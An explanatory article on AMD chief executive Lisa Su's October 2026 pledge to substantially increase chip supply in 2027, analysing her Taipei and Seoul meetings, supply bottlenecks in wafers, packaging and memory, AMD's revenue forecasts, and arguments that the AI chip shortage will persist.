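# AMD's pledge to substantially increase AI chip supply in 2027

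## What Lisa Su promised in Taipei, and what an AI chip needs

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors, including CPUs and GPUs. CPUs are the general-purpose processors that every computer and server runs on. AMD sells its server CPUs under the name EPYC, and the newest generation is Venice. GPUs began as graphics chips, but because they do many calculations in parallel, they are also the standard chips for training and running AI models. A GPU built for that work is called an AI accelerator. AMD's accelerators are the Instinct line, and the newest are the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X. AMD is the closest rival to Nvidia, the leader in AI accelerators.

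AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told reporters in Taipei on 6 October 2026 that the company would "substantially increase" its supply of AI chips in 2027. AMD owns no factories. It designs chips and pays other companies, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them, so keeping the promise depends on those companies' output.

The promise matters outside AMD because buyers want more AI computing power at current prices than suppliers can deliver. Su says AMD can see the demand and is lining up the supply to meet it. Some observers expect the shortage to continue no matter how much AMD can add, and others worry that demand will fall before the new capacity pays for itself.

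### The statement of 6 October

The fullest English record of what Su said is a Reuters report, which AsiaOne ran as *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). Su said AMD had managed to raise its supply during 2026, "and we're going to substantially increase our supply in 2027". She said one purpose of the trip was to make sure AMD's suppliers could raise production of both CPUs and GPUs.

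Asked about CPUs and GPUs, Su said AMD had expanded output a great deal in 2026 but demand still exceeded supply, according to 吳 (2026) in *超微蘇姿丰訪台密會台積電 證實在台百億美元投資將加碼*, a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA). She said TSMC, the packaging and test companies, and the makers of substrates (the small boards on which finished chips sit) were all adding capacity with AMD, but AMD needed more, which was part of why she had come. CNA's English service, Focus Taiwan, led with the same point in *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026).

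TVBS's *蘇姿丰快閃訪台固樁！見台積電、鴻海等供應鏈 有望加碼投資台灣* reports that Su described mainly a shortage of CPUs, for which demand had jumped in 2026 and still exceeded supply even though AMD had expanded. CNA reports that she spoke about computing chips in general. Both accounts paraphrase, in Chinese, remarks she made at a hotel door, so the difference may come from which sentence each reporter wrote down. Still, the TVBS account is a reason to be careful about reading the pledge as one about AI accelerators.

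### Whom she met, and in what order

Su held the morning's meetings behind closed doors at the Mandarin Oriental hotel in Taipei. All the accounts agree that she began with Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, the largest contract manufacturer of electronics, and that her afternoon schedule included TSMC in Hsinchu.

They disagree about the companies in between. Reuters mentions only Foxconn as a meeting already held and TSMC as one still to come. 吳 reports that Su also met Acer, Asus and Quanta in the morning, whereas TVBS reports that she went on to those three after lunch. Two other reports support CNA's order, at least for Asus. *來台鞏固供應鏈！蘇姿丰：產能上升 但未來需求更多* (鍾, 2026) and *蘇姿丰快閃來台！聚焦台廠供應鏈產能 鴻海、華碩董座親赴會談* (三立新聞網, 2026) both place Asus chairman Jonney Shih at her hotel alongside Liu before 2 p.m. Su therefore most likely met Foxconn first, then Asus and probably Acer and Quanta, all before or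 around midday.

Su promised the substantial increase when she talked to reporters at midday, before her meeting that day with TSMC, the supplier on which the increase most depends. CNA's headline refers to the meeting, but the story went out at 14:45, and in it she speaks of the Hsinchu visit as still to come. She was therefore relying on arrangements AMD already had, or on her confidence of getting new ones, and not on a deal struck with TSMC that afternoon.

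Su travelled from Taiwan to South Korea because AMD needed memory. Samsung and SK hynix, two of the world's main memory makers, are Korean, and Su had told reporters in Taipei that AMD was working closely with memory suppliers to secure enough. The Korea Herald's *AMD CEO to visit S. Korea this week for partnerships* (2026) reported that she would meet semiconductor executives and government officials. A week earlier, The Korea Times' *AMD chief to visit Korea next month* (2026) had reported plans for a gathering with Korean AI chip start-ups on 8 October.

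Su ended up doing all of it on 7 October. She met a vice-minister and a group of Korean AI companies in the morning, followed by the head of SK hynix. She then went to an event for computer gamers and finally spent three hours and sixteen minutes, including dinner, at Samsung's offices in Seoul (권 and 황, 2026, *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의*). Between appointments, she told reporters that semiconductors are a "team sport". 권 (2026), in *리사 수 AMD CEO "한국 게이머는 세계 최고…삼성·SK와 3~5년 내다본다"*, explains that this means the makers of memory, processors and packaging have to match their technology and schedules to one another.

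### What was new since May

Su had given much the same message in Taipei less than five months earlier. On 22 May 2026, she said there that AMD was asking its partners to produce more because of strong demand for AI, Lee and Blanchard reported for Reuters in *AMD asking partners to ramp up production, CEO says*.

According to the news site Domino Theory, the request was based on Su's expectation that the CPU market would grow by more than 35% a year for five years, which compounds to about four and a half times its starting size. She attributed this growth to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. AMD says a chatbot service needs at least four GPUs for every CPU, while agentic systems are moving towards one for one. A full move from four-to-one to one-to-one would quadruple the number of CPUs a data centre needs for the same number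 of GPUs.

AMD's (2026) July slides show how those CPUs are used. Some run ordinary web and database servers, as they always have. Some sit inside GPU servers as the "host node", the processor that manages the machine and feeds data to the accelerators. Others fill servers of their own, where AI agents run programs in "sandboxes", closed-off environments where mistakes can do little harm. AMD has an interest in this forecast because it sells the CPUs. But the mechanism is plausible, and it explains why AMD keeps talking about CPU supply even though most people now discuss it as a maker of AI accelerators.

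The October pledge went in a familiar direction, but Su could now report that AMD had raised output since May, that its partners had done as she asked, and that demand still exceeded supply. She told 吳 (2026), in *談台海衝突應變 蘇姿丰：台灣對半導體供應鏈至關重要*, that Helios, AMD's new rack-scale AI system, had been shipping on schedule since the third quarter and that volumes would rise over the following quarters. Helios combines Instinct GPUs, EPYC CPUs and networking in one cabinet. The next generation of accelerators, still a plan in May, had begun to ramp up by October, and any increase in 2027 would build on that. Su also said that AMD would raise the 10 billion dollars it had announced in May for its Taiwanese supply chain, and that it now plans three to five years ahead with its partners.

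### What she left out

Su gave no figure for "substantially", as Wedelek (2026) points out in *AMD zapowiada zwiększenie podaży chipów w 2027 roku*, a note on a Polish hardware site. The word "massively" in TechSpot's *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027* (2026) is TechSpot's own. A rise of a quarter would arguably fit what Su said, and so would a doubling.

Su also didn't say how AMD would measure the increase. AMD could count chips, revenue or total computing power, which can grow at different rates. If each MI455X does more work than the accelerator it replaces, AMD can deliver more computing power without shipping more GPUs. If prices rise, revenue can grow even if chip shipments and computing power don't.

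She did not say how much of the increase would be CPUs and how much GPUs, or who would get the chips. She told reporters that Venice was selling well to businesses and to hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. She did not say how much each group could expect in 2027. This may be the most important omission for the general shortage, because a buyer without a contract cannot tell from the pledge whether any of the extra chips will be for sale or whether a few large customers have already reserved them all.

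Investors seemed content without the details. TechSpot noted that AMD's shares were up almost 4% that day and had nearly tripled since the start of the year.

### From silicon disc to rack

To judge a promise like this one it helps to know what has to happen before AMD can ship anything. Take a single MI455X.

AMD designs the chip, and TSMC makes the parts that calculate. TSMC starts with an advanced wafer, a silicon disc on which a chipmaker builds circuits with its newest processes, such as TSMC's 2-nanometre process. (The figure is a label for a generation of technology and no longer measures any particular part of the chip.) Each wafer yields many separate pieces of silicon, called dies, some of which are faulty. Large processors combine several dies. AMD lists both a 2-nanometre and a 6-nanometre process for Venice, because a designer can reserve the scarce, expensive process for the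 dies that gain most from it and make the rest on an older one.

Meanwhile the memory makers produce the high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. This is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with the dies stacked on top of one another so that they can sit right beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Accelerators in 2026 use the HBM4 generation. Su said in Seoul that the MI455X and Helios both use HBM4 and that AMD gets it from Samsung and SK hynix. The arrangement with Samsung goes back to a memorandum of understanding that Samsung (2026) announced on 18 March. It covers HBM4 for the MI455X and DDR5, the standard type of memory module, for EPYC processors and Helios. Such a memorandum normally records what two companies intend to do. It is weaker than a purchase commitment, which is a binding promise to buy set quantities in future, often with money paid in advance.

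Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory stacks closely on one base so that they work as a single processor. TSMC's main method for AI accelerators is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the dies and the HBM side by side on a thin layer with extremely fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to the rest of the machine. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips, according to Domino Theory, and Nvidia has secured around 60% of TSMC's capacity, leaving AMD to share the rest with every other customer. Taiwanese specialists such as ASE, SPIL and Powertech (PTI) also package chips, and AMD is investing with them to expand packaging capacity.

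Testing comes next, though manufacturers also test at several earlier points. A fault costs more the later it appears, because one bad memory stack or joint can spoil a package full of good silicon. A packaging line with many failures therefore uses up wafers and memory without adding to the chips AMD can sell.

A working accelerator still has to be built into a larger system. Contract manufacturers, including Foxconn and Quanta, two of the largest, mount accelerators on boards with CPUs, DDR5 memory, power supplies, cooling and network connections. Asus and Acer, the other companies Su saw in Taipei, sell computers under their own brands. Helios reaches the customer as a complete cabinet, which needs a building and electricity before it can run.

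### Output equals the scarcest input

None of these inputs can stand in for another. An accelerator with no memory beside it is useless, however many spare wafers TSMC has, and HBM stacks are of no use to AMD until somebody can package them. Economists describe production of this kind with a Leontief function, after the economist Wassily Leontief. If $W$, $P$ and $M$ are the numbers of chips for which AMD has enough wafers, packaging and memory, then the number of finished chips is

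$$Q = \min(W, P, M)$$

and the same formula extends to substrates, testing and racks.

Some invented numbers make the consequence easier to see. Suppose AMD has wafers for 100 chips, packaging for 80 and memory for 60. (Real figures for AMD are not public.)

| Invented case | Wafers for | Packaging for | Memory for | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Half as many wafers again | 150 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
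| Half as much memory again | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Enough of everything for 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

AMD starts with 60 chips. Buying 50% more wafers adds none. Buying 50% more memory adds 20, at which point packaging becomes the limit and the last 10 units of memory go unused. To double its output from 60 to 120, AMD needs only 20% more wafers but 50% more packaging and twice the memory. An outsider therefore learns very little from an announcement that one supplier is expanding, unless that supplier is the one limiting output.

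Sources differ on which input limits supply. In May Domino Theory described advanced packaging as AMD's bottleneck. Jon Peddie Research, a firm of graphics-market analysts, called memory allocation the "single biggest constraint facing any GPU vendor in 2026". In Taipei, Su asked for more advanced wafers, said that the whole industry needed more packaging, and described memory as tight. These statements can be reconciled. When a manufacturer raises output quickly, easing one shortage makes another input the limit, and suppliers who plan around the same forecast may all run close to their limits at once. Su said AMD's joint planning aims to have all the capacity arrive at the same time, which is consistent with the formula.

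The rule is strict only in the short run and for a single product. AMD can keep surplus wafers for a later quarter, qualify a second packaging company, or change what it makes. The last option matters for the October pledge because a server CPU needs advanced wafers and ordinary DDR5 memory but no HBM. At the starting point in the table, memory limits accelerators to 60 and leaves wafers for 40 more unused. To the extent that both products use the same TSMC process, AMD could turn those wafers into CPUs, provided it found the packaging and its customers found the DDR5. Its total supply would rise, perhaps substantially, while the number of AI accelerators stayed at 60. The rising shipments of Helios suggest that AMD means to increase both. But Su promised more CPUs and GPUs without saying how many of each, so AMD could keep the promise even if most of the growth came from CPUs.

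## AMD's case: demand is visible and the supply has been secured

Four weeks after the Taipei trip, Su quantified the pledge. On a call with financial analysts after AMD published its third-quarter results on 3 November 2026, she said revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027. AMD says this is credible because its largest customers have told it where and when they will install the chips, and because it has spent the year arranging the supply of parts.

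### The November results and the outlook for 2027

AMD's revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.4 billion in the quarter to 26 September (Dina, 2026, *AMD earnings*). Data centre revenue, which includes server CPUs and AI accelerators, rose 97% to $8.5 billion. That was 64% of AMD's sales, up from 47% a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled. Instinct and EPYC both set revenue records (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*), so the growth came from both of the products Su had talked about in Taipei.

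AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, up 27% from the third quarter. Analysts had expected $16.2 billion. Intel, AMD's old rival in CPUs, expects $15 billion to $16 billion for the same quarter, so AMD would outsell it for the first time. Su expects the number of Helios racks in use to rise substantially during the fourth quarter.

AMD had also raised its outlook for 2027 since its previous results on 4 August. In August Su expected server revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027, and in November she expected it to double. She had already suggested in August that an estimate of roughly $30 billion for 2027 revenue from Instinct accelerators might be too conservative (Wang, 2026, *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too low*). Three months later AMD expected its AI business to grow faster still (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations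 as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AMD expects the business to more than double.

Growth of 80% is over twice AMD's earlier target of more than 35%. In *AMD Just Doubled Its Own Long-Term Growth Target for 2027*, Ehsan (2026) writes that the gap raises serious questions about supply and who really controls the outcome.

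Su says AMD plans its deliveries with its customers. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle already have their first Helios racks running. An analyst asked whether customers would find the money and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems they plan to install in 2027. Su replied that AMD had a clear view of the customers' sites and power supplies and that "we know where the GPUs are going". A delivery schedule tied to particular buildings is better evidence of demand than a general market forecast, because a customer that has paid for a building and a power connection has good reason to take the chips.

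Still, a handful of companies account for much of this visible demand, and AMD has helped finance some of them. It has committed $5 billion to Anthropic and agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta. It has also given customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), the warrants' effect on AMD's accounts was a main topic of the November call.

### Why AI agents need CPUs as well as GPUs

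When someone asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a program, a language model running on accelerators reads the request and selects a file to inspect. A CPU opens the file and sends back the text. The model proposes a change, and the CPU applies it, rebuilds the program and runs the tests, which can take minutes. The model reads the error messages and tries again. An agent therefore needs the CPU at every step, while a chatbot needs it for little more than passing text in and out.

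If an average task takes $g$ hours of accelerator time and $c$ hours of CPU time, an operator needs about $c/g$ CPUs per accelerator to keep both busy. Agents raise $c$ a lot. They also raise $g$, because the model has to read and write more text at each step, so AMD can expect agents to increase sales of both products. Faster accelerators can also raise the ratio, even if agents do the same work. If next year's accelerator does the model's share of the work in half the time, $g$ halves and the operator needs twice as many CPUs per accelerator.

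Wheatley writes that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs, which is true of the programs an agent starts. The large language model directing those programs normally still runs on accelerators, so more CPUs do not reduce the need for GPUs.

AMD's recent sales fit the argument. Su said cloud providers had added a lot of EPYC capacity in the third quarter for agents, which she called "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". OpenAI chose EPYC chips as the host processors for the first accelerators of its own design, so AMD can earn money from an AI system even when the customer doesn't use AMD's accelerators. AMD has also launched Helion (distinct from Helios), a rack design with no GPUs. A Helion rack holds up to 144 Venice processors, which can together run nearly 74,000 streams of instructions at once.

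Record CPU sales could have other causes, though. Companies replace old servers whether or not they use agents, and AMD may be winning orders that Intel can't fill. Intel's shares fell by more than 30% in a day shortly before AMD reported, partly because investors doubted that it could meet demand.

AMD's forecasts suggest that it expects to take business from rivals. In August it said the market for server CPUs would grow by more than 50% a year, to about $220 billion by 2030 (Millward, 2026, *AMD Q2 Earnings*). If the market grows by 50% in 2027 while AMD's server revenue doubles, AMD's share rises by a third, and half of its extra revenue comes from that larger share. Buyers who can't get enough CPUs care about the growth of the whole market, which would be much slower than AMD's.

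AMD sharply raised its growth forecast for the server CPU market between May, when Su's figure was more than 35% a year, and August. Over five years, the August rate would make the market 7.6 times as large, compared with 4.5 times at the May rate. A long-range forecast that changes this much in three months is a weak basis for building factories, although AMD may have learned a lot in that time because agents were spreading quickly. Even on the August figures, server CPUs would be a much smaller business than accelerators, for which AMD expects a market of about $1.4 trillion in 2030.

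### What AMD has paid for so far

In August, AMD said that its suppliers had prepared early and that it could support high growth in server CPUs in 2027, according to the summary in Statementdog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In November, Su said the company had worked with its suppliers "to secure the wafers, substrates, advanced packaging, memory and other key components" for much faster growth, which is a slightly weaker claim than having them under contract. On the same call, she acknowledged that demand still exceeded supply, according to *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%* (郑, 2026).

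The balance sheet in AMD's second-quarter results (AMD, 2026) provides a partial check on its case. It shows what the company held, had paid for in advance and owed on 27 June.

| Billions of dollars | 27 December 2025 | 27 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 7.9 | 8.5 | +7% |
| Prepaid expenses and other current assets | 2.2 | 2.7 | +23% |
| Accounts payable | 2.9 | 5.4 | +83% |

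AMD's inventory, which includes finished chips, half-finished chips and materials, all valued at cost, hardly grew in the first half of 2026. The June stock would have lasted about five months at the second quarter's rate of sales, or little more than three at the rate the fourth-quarter forecast implies. AMD therefore had no large stockpile of chips for 2027, and keeping one would be unwise for a designer of fast-changing products.

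Prepayments are more relevant to the pledge, because a supplier that has to build a new production line may ask its customer for cash first in return for a claim on the output. Prepaid expenses and other assets used $991 million of AMD's cash in the first half of 2026, up from $377 million a year earlier. These lines also cover ordinary items such as insurance and software licences, so the $991 million is an upper limit on what AMD paid suppliers for future capacity in that period.

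Accounts payable, the money AMD owes for goods and services it has already received, changed the most, growing by $2.4 billion in six months. One would expect this from a company buying much more ahead of a busy second half, although the timing of AMD's payments can also affect the figure. Paying those bills uses cash, which may be one reason free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell by almost two thirds in the third quarter despite record revenue. S&P Global (2026) had already said in August that the gap between AMD's earnings growth and its cash generation was becoming more important.

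A balance sheet leaves out most purchase commitments. If AMD signs an order today for wafers that TSMC will deliver in 2027, the order doesn't appear among AMD's assets or debts until the wafers arrive or AMD pays. American companies disclose the larger commitments in notes to their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. AMD's August results release doesn't give a total for its purchase commitments.

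AMD expects a gross margin of about 55% in the fourth quarter, which means its products cost it about 45 cents per dollar of revenue. If that margin holds and revenue reaches $94 billion in 2027 (the next part of this section explains that figure), AMD will spend about $42 billion on making its products. Its inventory and prepayments in June totaled $11 billion, roughly a quarter of that amount, and AMD will have sold much of the inventory before 2027 begins. The claim that supply is secure therefore depends mainly on orders and reservations for future delivery.

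AMD can at least afford to make them. It had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and $3.2 billion of debt.

### What the outlook adds up to

AMD gives its 2027 outlook as a growth rate of 80%. Converting that to dollars requires adding up the 2026 quarters, three reported and one forecast, and applying the rate to the total.

| Billions of dollars | Total revenue | Data centre revenue |
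|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2026 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| Fourth quarter 2026 (forecast) | 17.0 | about 12.3 |
| 2026 | 52.2 | about 33.3 |
| 2027, at 80% growth | 93.9 | about 75.1 |

AMD did not split its fourth-quarter forecast by business, so the $12.3 billion for data centres is an inference. Su said data centre revenue would more than double in 2026. It was just over $16.6 billion in 2025, so doubling it gives about $33.3 billion, of which $21 billion came in the first three quarters. For 2027, the table puts data centre revenue at 80% of the total. 박 reports Su's forecast as about 80%, while 郑 reports it as more than 80%. AMD also said "more than" about overall growth, so the bottom row is closer to the minimum of its forecast than to a midpoint.

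The increase of almost $42 billion is larger than the $34.6 billion in revenue AMD reported for all of 2025, and the whole increase would come from data centres. AMD's other products, mainly chips for PCs, game consoles and industrial equipment, would bring in about $19 billion in both years, which is plausible since Su expects the PC market to shrink.

The same figures show how fast the accelerator business has to grow. Suppose the data centre business consists only of server CPUs and AI products, and let $a$ be AI revenue in 2026, in billions of dollars. CPU revenue in 2026 is then $33.3 - a$, and it doubles in 2027. What remains for AI in 2027 is

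$$75.1 - 2(33.3 - a) = 2a + 8.5$$

AI revenue therefore has to double and then grow by about another $8.5 billion, however AMD's 2026 data centre revenue divides between the two. If AI revenue is $10 billion in 2026, it has to reach $28.5 billion, and if it is $15 billion, $38.5 billion. AMD's separate forecasts are consistent with one another, since both results fit Su's statement that AI would more than double and are in the region of the $30 billion estimate she thought might be too low.

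Reaching $93.9 billion in 2027 would take 80% annual growth, and part of that would come from AMD starting the year with much higher sales than it had at the start of 2026. If quarterly revenue stayed at the $17 billion forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, 2027 revenue would be $68 billion, already 30% more than in 2026. To reach $93.9 billion, AMD would have to grow by about 13% a quarter. It has recently grown at least that fast, by 13% in the second quarter of 2026 and 16% in the third, and it forecasts 27% for the fourth. But it would have to sustain the 13% pace for another year from a much higher base, ending 2027 with quarterly revenue of about $28 billion.

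### Why revenue growth is not growth in chips

In Taipei, Su promised more supply, but these forecasts are for revenue, which is the number of units sold multiplied by the average price. If revenue grows by 80% while the average price rises by 20%, AMD has sold 50% more units, because 1.8 divided by 1.2 is 1.5. If the average price rises by 50%, it has sold only 20% more.

AMD said in August that both the number of server CPUs it sold and their average price had grown in the second quarter, for cloud companies and other businesses, and that it expected both to keep growing. Doubling server revenue in 2027 will therefore take fewer than twice as many CPUs. Su also said in November that components other than memory were getting more expensive, which gives AMD a reason to raise prices further.

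The move from chips to racks has a similar effect. If AMD sells 100 accelerators one year at a price of 1 each, it takes in 100. If the next year it sells 120 at 1.1 each, and customers also buy CPUs, networking and other equipment worth 0.4 with each one, revenue is 120 × 1.5, or 180. Revenue has then grown by 80% on 20% more accelerators. The size of this effect with Helios depends partly on who sells the rack. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro are due to ship Helios systems, and when one of them sells the rack, AMD presumably books revenue only for the parts it supplied.

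AMD's gross margin may already reflect the change. AMD expects it to slip from 56% in the third quarter to about 55% in the fourth. In August, it told analysts that AI products have lower margins than the company average early in a production ramp, while server CPUs have higher ones. Production faults account for some of the lower margin on AI products, and AMD expects them to become rarer as output grows. Parts that AMD buys from others and passes on to customers may also contribute.

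A higher price does not always mean less computing power per dollar, however. If a new accelerator costs twice as much as the old one and does three times the work, computing power grows faster than revenue. AMD's total chip count would also be a misleading measure, because it includes PC processors, which sell for a tiny fraction of the price of an accelerator. If PC sales fell, AMD could ship fewer chips in total and still add a great deal to the world's supply of AI computing power. The 80% forecast is good evidence that AMD expects to deliver much more in 2027, but it does not show how much more.

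### How AMD's forecasts for 2026 turned out

All of these figures come from AMD, which sells chips and whose share price depends on such figures. One way to judge them is to compare AMD's 2026 forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | When AMD made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Helios with MI450 GPUs from the third quarter of 2026 | November 2025 | First racks running at five customers by 3 November |
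| Second-quarter revenue of $11.2 billion | May 2026 | $11.5 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue of $13.0 billion, give or take $0.3 billion | August 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Server revenue up more than 80% in the second half | August 2026 | More than doubled in the third quarter |
| Revenue growth above 35%, later "substantially above" | Raised August 2026 | 51%, if the fourth quarter meets its forecast |

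AMD has met or beaten every forecast that has come due. The most impressive was for Helios, which AMD scheduled about a year ahead, although it was a new kind of product that needed new chips, new memory and new racks at the same time. The revenue forecasts are weaker evidence because AMD gives them after the quarter has begun, when many of the chips are already in production. Companies also tend to set such forecasts a little low because investors punish a miss, so beating them by about 3% twice in a row is fairly ordinary.

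This record also covers only a period in which demand rose faster than AMD could meet it, so AMD could sell whatever it made and its forecasts would fail only if production did. Forecasts can also fail when a company has the supply but can't sell it, as happened to AMD the year before. In the second quarter of 2025, it took about $800 million in charges, mostly to write down inventory, after the US government restricted exports of the MI308, an accelerator AMD sold to China. AMD later recovered some of the money.

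The risk disclosures in AMD's August results are more cautious than its chief executive's statements. The many risks listed include the loss of a significant customer and the availability of components, "such as memory supply". Such lists are routine, but memory supply has since been raised as a concern elsewhere. EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026) reports that AMD was still forecasting a doubling of server revenue at the start of December, but that a lack of memory could hold back the server market. Server buyers who can't find enough DDR5 have little reason to buy the extra CPUs. Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, said some memory makers expect shortages to last through 2030.

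## The case that scarcity will outlast AMD's ramp

AI computing power could stay scarce even if Su fully keeps her promise that AMD will sell more and the company meets all its forecasts. Scarcity depends on how much all suppliers can deliver and how much all buyers want at current prices.

People who expect scarcity to last make two separate arguments. The first is that demand will grow faster than the total supply of AI chips. The second is that part of AMD's increase will come from the same supply of wafers, packaging and memory that Nvidia, Google and others use, so its growth will change who gets chips more than how many exist. The second argument would still hold if demand levelled off, and the first could hold even if AMD had its own factories.

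### Who expects the shortage to last

TSMC's opinion carries the most weight because the company makes the advanced chips for nearly every AI company. In June 2026 its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that TSMC would need a long time to catch up with demand (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before ...’*). "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he told reporters the same day (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A month later he said the gap in advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, 2026, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*).

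On its results call of 15 October, nine days after Su's pledge, TSMC said it had seen no sign of slowing demand. Reports of its outlook for 2027 differ. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. But 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports Wei as saying that customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. Both accounts describe a large gap, and neither reports that TSMC expects to close it in 2027.

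The evidence from other industries is less direct. Papermaster said some memory makers expect shortages through 2030. Cloud companies' expectations show mainly in their budgets, and those of OpenAI, an AI laboratory, show in its contracts. In 2025 AMD announced that OpenAI would install 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations, with work on the first gigawatt to begin in the second half of 2026. A customer that expected chips to be plentiful would have less reason to commit so far ahead, although AMD also gave OpenAI a financial reason to sign.

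TSMC gains from talk of a shortage because worried customers order earlier and haggle less. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain heard the October call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly. In late November, Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, said that short-term swings had not affected the industry's growth and that TSMC's advanced capacity was still short of demand, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026). He was speaking at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to maintain confidence in the economy, a setting that encouraged optimism.

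TSMC has to pay for any factory its customers don't end up needing, so it has good reason to check their forecasts. It says it looks at cloud companies' finances, construction sites and power supplies as well as their orders, and it has sent staff to the United States to inspect data centre projects. Even after these checks, it estimates that demand exceeds supply. That estimate is better evidence of scarcity than a count of orders, because customers worried about shortages often order more than they need.

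### Why demand could outrun total supply

Whether a shortage ends depends on its size as well as on how fast supply and demand grow. Suppose buyers want 130 units of computing power this year and suppliers can deliver 100. If supply grows by 50%, to 150, the shortage ends only if demand grows by less than about 15%. If demand grows by 40%, to 182, buyers are short by 32 units instead of 30, although supply grew faster than demand. As a share of supply, the gap narrows from 30% to 21%. Wei's uncertainty about whether the gap will widen or narrow is therefore compatible with confidence that a gap will remain.

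The TSMC capacity AMD needs most, at 2 nanometres, will more than double in 2027, according to the October call transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). But 2-nanometre chips brought in only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 33% for 3-nanometre and 28% for 5-nanometre chips. Doubling that quarter's 2-nanometre revenue alone would raise the total by 8%. That understates the coming increase, because 2-nanometre production was still ramping up, but doubling capacity at the newest process still wouldn't double the world's supply of AI chips. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year.

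Factories that open during 2027 will add less to that year's supply than their opening dates suggest. TSMC expects its second Arizona plant to start volume production in the third quarter. Wafers take months to process, and the chips then need packaging, testing and assembly into racks, so most of the plant's accelerators would reach data centres in 2028.

In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% because of stronger demand but kept its capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). According to 张, analysts on average expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Even $90 billion would add little to chip supply in 2027, because a new factory takes years to build and equip.

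In early December, Wei singled out the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials and called the shortage of their chipmaking tools the root cause of TSMC's lack of wafers, according to *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026). This explanation is convenient for TSMC, which chose how much to build several years ago, but the company had also told investors in October that equipment was in short supply. If that is right, more money would not buy much more capacity in the short run.

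Customers have few alternatives to TSMC. Rißka argues in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* (June 2026) that neither Samsung nor Intel can fill the gap TSMC leaves, because Samsung missed the chance to expand and Intel postponed much of its own expansion. Tesla and SpaceX want to build a chip factory called Terafab. TSMC is discussing a role in it and insists on running any plant it takes part in, but those talks are too early to affect supply in 2027.

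Demand is growing for CPUs as well as accelerators. TSMC said in October that AI agents need far more CPUs than the industry can currently supply, according to 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026). AMD makes both chips from advanced wafers, so relieving one shortage faster would slow relief of the other.

Wei also expects freely available AI models to increase demand, since they make AI cheaper and so attract more users. But demand for chips rises only if use grows by a larger factor than computing power per task falls. If each task takes half as much computing power, for example, people must run more than twice as many tasks. Agents make large increases in use plausible, but TSMC has given no figures showing whether use will grow enough.

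### How much of AMD's growth comes from a shared pool

AMD and its rivals hire the same manufacturer, TSMC. Wei said in October that every company in AI works with TSMC. Nvidia has its accelerators made there, as do cloud companies such as Google that design their own. TSMC's output is nearly fixed in the short run, and the company decides how to divide it among these customers.

Suppose the pool yields 100 accelerators in 2026, of which AMD gets 10, and grows by 30% in 2027. (These numbers are invented.)

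| | 2026 | 2027, same shares | 2027, AMD grows by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| All other designers | 90 | 117 | 112 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 130 |

AMD gains 8 accelerators. It would have gained 3 of them by keeping its old share of a larger pool, and the other 5 would otherwise have gone to its rivals. Those rivals still get more than in 2026. Buyers as a group get 130 whether or not AMD's share grows.

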